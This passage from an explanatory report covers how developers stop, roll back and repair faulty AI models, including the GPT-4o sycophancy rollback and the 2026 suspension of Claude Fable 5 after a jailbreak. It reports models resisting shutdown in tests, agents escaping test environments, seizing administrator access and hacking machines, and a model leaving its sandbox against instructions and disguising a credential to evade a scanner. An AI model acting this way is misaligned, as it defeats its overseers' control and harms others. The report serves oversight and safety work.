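A stop should not depend on the model's cooperation, since the model itself may be faulty. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in 2025 tests by the research firm Palisade, and that one did so despite an instruction to allow the shutdown.

This can matter even when a model is only pursuing its task and has no wish to survive. OpenAI found that its earlier models would usually give up and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a closed test environment. A newer model, trained to work on long tasks, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the environment. A developer that had relied on models giving up would have lost that safeguard by switching to the newer model, even if it changed nothing else.

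Even a cooperative model may be unable to stop itself. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes an Anthropic test in which the model recognised a problem and tried to abort its task, but the test software was set up wrongly and the command failed. The model then resumed the task, left its test environment and broke into someone else's machine. It stopped only when it used up its token budget, a fixed allowance of text it could read and write.

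That budget was a crude control, but it worked without an alarm or a human decision. Nuclear plants and airlines similarly limit how long they operate with broken equipment. A budget small enough to prevent harm would also cut short a lot of useful work, so it can only serve as a backstop. But a developer that gives each agent a fixed allowance knows in advance how much that agent can do if every other control fails.

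Control Room works without the model's help, but it depends on the engine software to carry out the check and on the machines to run that software faithfully. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports a September 2025 warning from Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, that most safety work is in software and assumes the underlying hardware is secure. Ho wanted kill switches built into the computing clusters, with instruments to detect abnormal behaviour.

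The July incident strengthens that argument, because agents gained administrator-level control of a research cluster. They did not face Control Room, and nobody knows whether they could have defeated it. But a model with that much control over the machines running the engines might be able to alter the check. A power cutoff that no computer on the cluster can override would still work. Like the manual switch at Salem, it would give staff a second, independent way to shut down.

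Cutting power to a cluster would end every job on it, not only the model's, and staff would still have to know which clusters held the model. It makes sense as a backup in case Control Room orders a stop and the model's output continues.

### Copies and actions that no switch reaches

Every control described so far works only on machines that the developer can reach. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They can take the files off their own website and close their own service, but a downloaded copy runs on its owner's machines, with no account check, outside classifier or Control Room. The developer's last chance to stop an open-weight model is therefore before release.

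A developer also cannot shut down a stolen copy. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 11 minutes to copy, which is less time than OpenAI's monitors took to raise the alarm in September. If a developer shuts down its own servers after such a theft, its customers lose access, but the thief can still run the stolen copy.

Developers therefore have to protect the files before anything goes wrong. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the saved versions of the affected models into restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. These steps make a later theft harder but would not recover a copy that someone had already stolen. A thief still needs suitable chips to run a very large model, so companies that rent out computing power may be able to refuse service if they recognise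 the model.

Stopping a model does not undo what it has done. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used to exchange messages. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials, and shutting down the agents could not undo their copying of four private collections of code.

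One model can also use what another has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left in an OpenAI system, and used them to regain administrator access. To prevent this, staff would have had to find and cancel the keys, since shutting down the original model the day before would not have been enough.

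## When can a developer go back to an earlier model, and when must it repair or retrain?

After a shutdown, users wait until the developer brings back an earlier version, repairs the faulty one or trains a replacement. Bringing back an earlier version is usually fastest, because it already exists and has served real users. It works only if the developer kept everything that version needs and the fault comes from something that has changed since then.

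### What a developer has to keep

A developer needs more than the stored weights to roll back a model, because each version works with a particular system prompt, set of safety classifiers and set of tool formats. A tool format is the exact form in which the model makes a request, such as a file search, and receives the result. Suppose the new version of an office assistant identifies files by number and the old one identified them by name. If engineers restore the old weights but keep the new tool software, the assistant will request files by name and the software will reject every request.

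Settings can differ between versions too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, lets users choose how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the default is now higher for Claude Opus 4.7 than for every other model, so engineers who replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 would also have to change the default. A developer can avoid such mismatches by storing the weights, prompt, classifiers, tool formats and settings as one numbered release and restoring them together. Even then, incoming requests may no longer suit the old release, which is how Knight Capital's rollback increased its losses.

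Rollback is common in AI services, though mostly for software around the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers ended 15.2% of the severe incidents by rolling back software or settings and only 7.6% by fixing code, although code bugs had caused 21.5%. In one case, the code for customising models had become incompatible with the code for running them, and engineers solved the problem by restoring the earlier engine software for users in certain regions.

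### Moving the traffic back

To roll back a fleet of servers safely, engineers work in batches. They stop sending new requests to the first batch, let it finish those in progress, load the old release and run test questions on it. They then send the batch a small share of real traffic and compare the old release's errors, speed and answers with those of the faulty version. If the old release does well, they roll back the remaining servers.

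Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, and each group of chips that runs one copy can load them at 10 gigabytes a second:

2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 200 seconds

Suppose also that the fleet has 100 such groups, and that engineers change ten at a time and allow 15 minutes for each batch. The whole change takes 150 minutes, including 33 minutes of loading. About half of all requests during those 150 minutes still go to the faulty version, which is about 1.25 million requests if the fleet receives a million an hour.

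The fleet also has to run with a tenth of its groups missing. If it was 95% busy beforehand, the remaining groups would have to run at 106% of their capacity, so some requests would wait or fail.

Standby groups help with both problems. They sit idle with the old release loaded in memory. When engineers redirect traffic to them, an equal number of groups that were running the faulty version become free and can all reload at once. With 25 standby groups, a quarter of the traffic moves immediately and another quarter moves every 15 minutes. The table assumes that each group costs $50 an hour and that redirecting traffic takes no time.

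| Standby groups | Time to move all traffic | Requests still reaching the faulty version | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 min | 1,250,000 | None |
| 10 | 135 min | 1,125,000 | $4.4 million |
| 25 | 45 min | 375,000 | $11 million |
| 50 | 15 min | 125,000 | $22 million |
| 100 | Almost none | Almost none | $44 million |

Ten standby groups keep capacity steady but save little time. Going from 50 to 100 standby groups saves 15 minutes and costs another $22 million a year. A developer could lower the cost by giving standby groups research work that can be interrupted, though they would then need 200 seconds to load the old release. It could also keep them only for the first week or two after each new release.

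If the fault is dangerous, the developer should not leave the faulty version running while it works through the batches. It could shut the model down, reload all 100 groups at once and reopen after 15 minutes. That would turn away 250,000 requests instead of sending 1.25 million to the faulty version. But the developer could not first test the old release on a small share of traffic, and the storage system would have to deliver 1,000 gigabytes a second.

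Real incidents often last much longer than the example. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 severe incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025, most of them timeouts, crashes and similar failures. The longest quarter of incidents lasted more than about 32 hours in April and more than about 49 hours in May. Urgent code and configuration changes took longest because engineers had to validate them. Moving work off failing machines was quicker, but a shortage of spare chips limited it.

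### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which made it a safety problem. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

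The fault came from the later stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so the new signal probably favoured agreeable answers and weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

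OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour gave good results, as did an A/B test that measured how a small number of users reacted to the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no sycophancy test that could have confirmed this. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

Those measurements would have been just as misleading during the rollback. If engineers had moved 1% of traffic to the old version and compared ratings, the faulty version might well have scored higher. Engineers need to compare the versions on the fault that prompted the rollback, and they may need to write a new test for it first.

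By Sunday OpenAI clearly saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it expected to remove much of the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A 150-minute rollback would have shortened the five days from first release to full rollback by less than a fifth, because OpenAI took most of that time to notice the fault.

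The previous version may have had a milder form of the same fault. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complaining about "the last couple of" updates, which suggests it began before 24 April. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced and kept working on fixes. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user ratings are good.

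### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

OpenAI at least knew which update to reverse, but Anthropic did not in August 2025, when three faults in its serving system overlapped. Two of them were the routing error and the setting that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third bug affected how Claude chooses words. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, then picks from the more likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most likely piece, and it added a workaround. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely pieces, which now sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on what the chips had computed just before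 and whether debugging tools were running.

| Fault | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | 30 |
| Thai or Chinese characters | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Word-choice bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26 August | 4 September | 9 |
| Word-choice bug in Claude Opus 3 | 26 August | 12 September | 17 |

It took nearly all of this time to notice the faults and find their causes. Engineers reversed the character fault the same day they identified it. The routing fix took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. Anthropic closed the case in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, a day before the date it gives for completing the fix on Amazon Bedrock.

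About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The rest saw nothing wrong, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change in how the company spread requests across servers.

None of these faults was in the weights, so loading earlier weights would not have fixed them. Anthropic could have reversed everything it had changed since 4 August without waiting for a diagnosis. That would probably have ended all three faults, but it would also have removed a month of unrelated improvements and repairs. Reversing a single suspect change removes much less of that work. Anthropic did this for the word-choice bug on Claude Sonnet 4, even though it could not reproduce the bug on that model.

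Claude Code had a similar set of faults in the spring of 2026, and again the weights were not affected. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed the change after 34 days because users preferred better answers. A bug introduced on 26 March made Claude keep forgetting its earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff, who fixed it after 15 days. The last fault was an instruction to keep answers short, added to the system prompt on 16 April. Engineers found it by removing lines from the prompt and retesting the model, and took it out after four days.

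### When the earlier version is no help

Before choosing an earlier version to restore, a developer can easily check which ones share the fault by running every stored version on the requests that exposed it.

The earlier version may also no longer be in service. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and InfoCity's *OpenAI GPT-4o ilə vidalaşır* (2026) reports that the company reversed its decision after 24 hours. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers, according to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day* (2026). A company that still runs a model for some customers needs only more machines to offer it to others. If the model exists only as stored files, the company also needs software that can still run it, and engineers may have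 changed that software many times since the model last ran.

Older models can lack newer protections. Some users had become strongly attached to GPT-4o, and InfoCity reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, promised that newer models would limit such attachment. For instance, if a user asked one of them to make a decision about a personal relationship, it would set out the advantages and risks and leave the choice to the user. If OpenAI had to return to GPT-4o in an emergency, it would lose that protection unless engineers could add it through the prompt or a classifier. People who want to misuse a model have also had more time to find weaknesses in an older one.

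Software that users have built on a newer model can also make a rollback harder. When OpenAI retired its older models, it moved the customised assistants people had built on them to GPT-5.2. Instructions that users have since rewritten for GPT-5.2 may work badly on an older model. Anthropic began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before that model's release. Other companies that build on a model presumably do similar work, and a sudden rollback gives them no time to undo it.

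### Repairs, from hours to months

A developer that cannot go back to an earlier model can start with the quickest repair while working on slower ones. Engineers can change a system prompt within hours, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night before its rollback. But this leaves the weights unchanged, so the fault can return whenever the model fails to follow the instruction. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks.

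A new instruction can also introduce a new problem. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, so a careful prompt repair takes time to test as well as to write.

A new safety classifier usually takes longer to produce than a new prompt, because staff have to collect examples of the harm and of innocent requests that resemble it. Training is still relatively quick because classifiers are small, and Anthropic used this repair for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. A classifier leaves the fault in the model, so anything it misses gets through. Classifiers can also malfunction, and Chen and colleagues found that faulty filters accounted for 3.8% of severe incidents. Some let harmful text through,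 and others blocked valid requests.

Further training changes the model's weights and probably takes weeks or months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, and each needed further training followed by tests. Elon Musk's xAI confirmed in late May 2026 that it had finished training the base model for Grok 4.5. A month later, further training was still noticeably improving the model, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026).

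An emergency can delay this repair by putting the training computers out of use. OpenAI restricted its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because the people who know how to train a fault out of a model need somewhere to run their experiments.

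Full retraining takes the longest. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that someone with a working setup could train its open model, which has 70 billion weights, in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. Frontier models can be far larger, though their developers also use more chips. Epoch AI's nine-month economic limit on training runs is rounded from 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2. If a run would take longer than the limit, the developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Epoch expects frontier runs to reach the limit in May 2027. If they do, and their length grows 1.4-fold a year, runs in late 2026 would take about seven and a half months.

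The predicted limit on training time is more doubtful than the growth trend. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, an online post that tests Epoch's theory, found that past runs mostly fit within the predicted limits, but that the data did not support the reasoning behind them. Epoch estimated the growth rate from the training times of 38 models, so the rate does not depend on that reasoning.

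Preparing for a final training run also takes time. Denain and Wu point out that companies first run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. A developer repeating a run could reuse most of this work, unless the fault came from the data or the design.

A developer may also have a newer base model nearly ready. Musk said in June 2026 that xAI would release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. A company can keep to such a schedule by training several models at once, even if each run takes longer than a month. A company that kept to it could replace a faulty base model with the next one within weeks, though it would have to check that the new model did not have the same fault.

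### How OpenAI brought back a paused model

OpenAI used several of these repairs in 2026 on an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. An earlier model would have been a poor substitute, since this one had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. But its persistence caused trouble. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, while the instructions for the public contest it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its closed test environment, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

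In another case, the model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so that the scanner would not detect the whole credential.

OpenAI paused access and turned such failures into new tests. It trained the model further, partly so that the model would remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

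Before restoring access, OpenAI rebuilt a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it in them again with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. That judgement seems too lenient for one of the misses, a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop. It did no harm only because it timed out before it ran.

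A replay is a better test than an invented scenario, because the model has already misbehaved in that situation. It may not match the original events exactly, because the model's choices are partly random and engineers can rebuild the original conditions only approximately. A small set of replays also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If OpenAI had replayed 20 independent failures and the safeguards had missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The rate could be higher for new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the old ones.

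OpenAI then restored limited internal access and kept monitoring the model. On 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards. That result applies only to monitored work, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were running in tests without such monitoring. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards strict and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment could let through something that the original version caught, so OpenAI would need to run the replay again after each one.

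## What happened when the US government had Claude Fable 5 switched off?

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and restore its internal model, but in June 2026 the US government made both decisions for Anthropic, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both products use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners that use it to defend important software.

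Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Soon after Fable 5's release on 9 June, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials on 11 June about something else. Jassy mentioned the jailbreak, and the officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day.

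### The afternoon and evening of 12 June

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) gives the time of the government's first call, and Anthropic recorded when the letter arrived. Monitoring websites kept copies of the companies' notices. Anthropic's is in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Amazon's is in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) has the notice from Netlify, a web company whose customers could reach Fable 5 through its service. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the programmer Willison published a log from a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering.

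| Eastern time | Event | Time from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1:15 p.m. | Officials call Anthropic and set a 90-minute deadline | 4 h 6 min before |
| 2:45 p.m. | The deadline passes | 2 h 36 min before |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min after |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min after |
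| 9:57 p.m. | Willison's script gets its last answer | 4 h 36 min after |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's script fails | 4 h 38 min after |
| 4:25 a.m., 13 June | Netlify reports that requests are failing | 11 h 4 min after |

Accounts differ on what officials demanded at 1:15 p.m. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they told Anthropic to withdraw the models, while Herrera and Nolan write that officials let the company choose between that and fixing the bypass. Anthropic asked what exactly the concern was, and both models were still running when the deadline passed.

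The script failed 8 hours and 44 minutes after the first call. Some of the time after the letter was still spent deciding what to do. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline. The 69 minutes between Anthropic's notice and the failed request are a better estimate of how long the shutdown itself took, although the company may have started closing some routes before it posted the notice. An instant switch would have saved roughly those 69 minutes, whereas meeting the first deadline would have ended Willison's access more than seven hours earlier.

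Willison's log shows when one account lost access through Anthropic's own API, but not when every route closed. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry, programming tools such as GitHub Copilot, and two Amazon services, Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off users on Bedrock, so the speed of the shutdown there depended on Amazon's staff on a Friday night. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m., but they do not distinguish between the routes. Netlify's notice came more than six hours later, after its customers' requests had probably been failing for most of the night.

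The shutdown was an easy test of Anthropic's ability to withdraw a model. Anthropic's staff controlled their own computers, nobody was known to have stolen the weights, and no agent was interfering with the machines, as OpenAI's agents could have done in July. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so customers had little time to build on it. Older models also stayed available. The error message in Willison's log included an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, and GitHub kept that model and other Claude models running in Copilot (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic has therefore not shown that it could withdraw a model with no substitute, or stop all its models at once.

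Anthropic has not shown that it could stop using the models internally either. It announced that it was disabling them for customers, and the order barred its foreign staff, but not its American staff, from using them.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for violating the order.

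Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Online services typically know a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would have cut off an American working in Paris but not a Canadian in Seattle. Even a check that wrongly passed only 1% of foreign users would have left a million people with forbidden access if there were 100 million such users.

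It was unclear who counted as foreign. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the order covered green card holders, who are permanent residents, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* interprets the regulations as exempting lawful residents. Anthropic had a few hours to comply and removed both models for everyone.

The government may have wanted this outcome. When Amodei called back that night, Lutnick told him that taking the models offline was the goal, according to a US official who spoke to Axios. If so, even a perfect nationality check, which would have met the letter's terms, would not have satisfied the officials behind it. A source quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* blamed fast-moving technology and personality clashes for the hasty use of a blunt instrument.

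A developer can limit a shutdown to particular models, users or requests only if its systems already distinguish them. Anthropic could switch off models individually, so the other Claude models kept running. It knew which organisations used Mythos 5, so it could later use a list to restore their access. It could also sort requests by subject, because Fable 5's classifiers already sent risky questions about cybersecurity to Opus 4.8.

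Sorting requests by subject would have fitted the fault best. Anthropic could have sent every request involving software security to Opus 4.8 while it worked on a repair, without affecting people who used Fable 5 to draft contracts. But this would have relied on the classifiers, which Amazon's researchers had just got past. Although a broader filter is harder to evade than a narrow one, officials who no longer trusted Anthropic's safeguards had some reason to want the model off until someone had tested those safeguards again.

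The order also wrongly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls could block some of the researchers needed for the repair from accessing the model. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks after the order, but only for Mythos 5. An order that stops a model should let the people repairing it keep working from the first day, under whatever supervision the government thinks necessary.

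### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government reasoned that if researchers in the US could get past Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. The letter cited a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. Officials already distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

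There were also reports that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* that nobody has explained the basis for this suspicion, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic tested other models on the same problems, and models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

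Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others reached similar conclusions. Several officials told reporters that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the research and signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. The signatories argued that the shutdown hurt defenders, who need the best tools to find weaknesses before attackers do.

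The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere, but it does not show what else the same method might have obtained. Fable 5's safeguards restrict access to abilities that the weaker models lack, so a flaw in those safeguards could be far more serious than the researchers' first results suggest. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached, which would explain why the government did not act against GPT-5.5.

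Anthropic replied that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. Before the release, outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a bypass that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. The public evidence on this bypass favours Anthropic's account. Axios reported that the government ran its own tests, but the official who mentioned them gave no results.

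The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person briefed on the conversations said that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was willing to discuss the fault but not to switch off its main product that afternoon.

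Some critics accepted that governments may need to stop a dangerous model but objected to how the US government stopped this one. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a fair and transparent process. It says the government had approved Fable 5's release, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Commerce Department's earlier tests had raised no significant concerns. Three days later, the department reversed course in a private letter that did not specify the problem.

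In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Lawyers questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

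### Nineteen days to return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Anthropic had no list of required tests, and its engineers had to find out in meetings what would satisfy the government. By contrast, after the failed trips at the Salem nuclear plant, the regulator had specified how many tests each replacement part must pass before the reactor could restart.

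According to Axios, the company at first wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the changes inadequate and asked for more. The heads of several agencies then approved the revised safeguards one by one.

| Date | Days after the letter | Step |
|---|---|---|
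| 26 June | 14 | The government allows Mythos 5 to return for listed organisations |
| 30 June | 18 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | 19 | Anthropic reopens Fable 5 on its own services |
| From 1 July | 19 or more | Cloud platforms restore Fable 5, route by route |

Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, probably because Anthropic knew exactly who would use it. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were over 100 of these organisations, including federal agencies. Anthropic could not vet Fable 5's users in the same way, so the model's return depended on better safeguards.

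The main fix was a new safety classifier, trained to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

A 99% block rate protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

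1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, because a request that fails once will often fail again. Repeated attempts also give Anthropic more chances to detect them through monitoring. It keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days to look for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. The classifier therefore works best as one of several safeguards.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, but even a small one would be noticeable. If programmers sent ten million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.5%, it would interrupt 50,000 of them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked questions about basic biology. Anthropic had already chosen to block many requests that were probably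 safe, which it calls a safety margin, and it promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks. Each change needs another test against the original bypass, just as OpenAI's adjustments to the safeguards on its internal model needed retesting.

Fable 5 came back in stages, as it had gone offline. On 1 July it returned to Anthropic's own website, programming interface and coding tools, and the company said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found that one route on Bedrock worked at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time that day, while two others still returned errors.

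The model's return was conditional. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### A severity scale for bypasses

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

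Assessors score a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

The total gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If the first score is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0.

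Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today ordinary scanners detect it, so the same bypass would score zero.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would also score zero, because weaker models could do the same things. But the government worried about what else the method might unlock, and the draft lets assessors stop before they reach that question. A powerful bypass could score low if a researcher tries it only on easy problems. Before scoring the first question, assessors should therefore try the method on problems that weaker models cannot solve. It would also help if someone other than the developer did the scoring, since the developer loses money if the model goes offline.

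Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast it responds, and has promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a bypass in the most severe class. It has not proposed a level at which a developer should switch the model off. The company has also opened a public programme for reporting bypasses of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the programme as much more transparent than usual, because researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic and may warn other developers with the same problem. But the programme accepts only cybersecurity bypasses, so someone who got past Fable 5's biology safeguards would have to report it another way.

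## What happens to the people and systems that depend on a model when it stops?

Anthropic gave customers little more than an hour's notice to find a substitute for Fable 5 before withdrawing it, and some may not have seen the notice.

Shutting down a model can leave those who depend on it with lost service, changed behaviour and unfinished tasks. Suppose a wholesaler uses a model to answer customers' emails, read suppliers' invoices and, as an agent, pay them. If the developer shuts the model down, the emails go unanswered unless a fallback model takes over, and the fallback may read some invoices differently. If the agent was halfway through a batch of payments, staff have to find out which suppliers were paid, even with a fallback running.

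### Lost service in June 2026

Willison (2026) recorded a 404 error, the code web servers return when something does not exist. The error's text recommended Opus 4.8, but programs usually act on the code and ignore the text. Many programs retry when the code means the server is busy, but stop after a 404. A program that called Fable 5 would have stayed broken until someone changed it, unless its programmer had already written a rule for trying another model.

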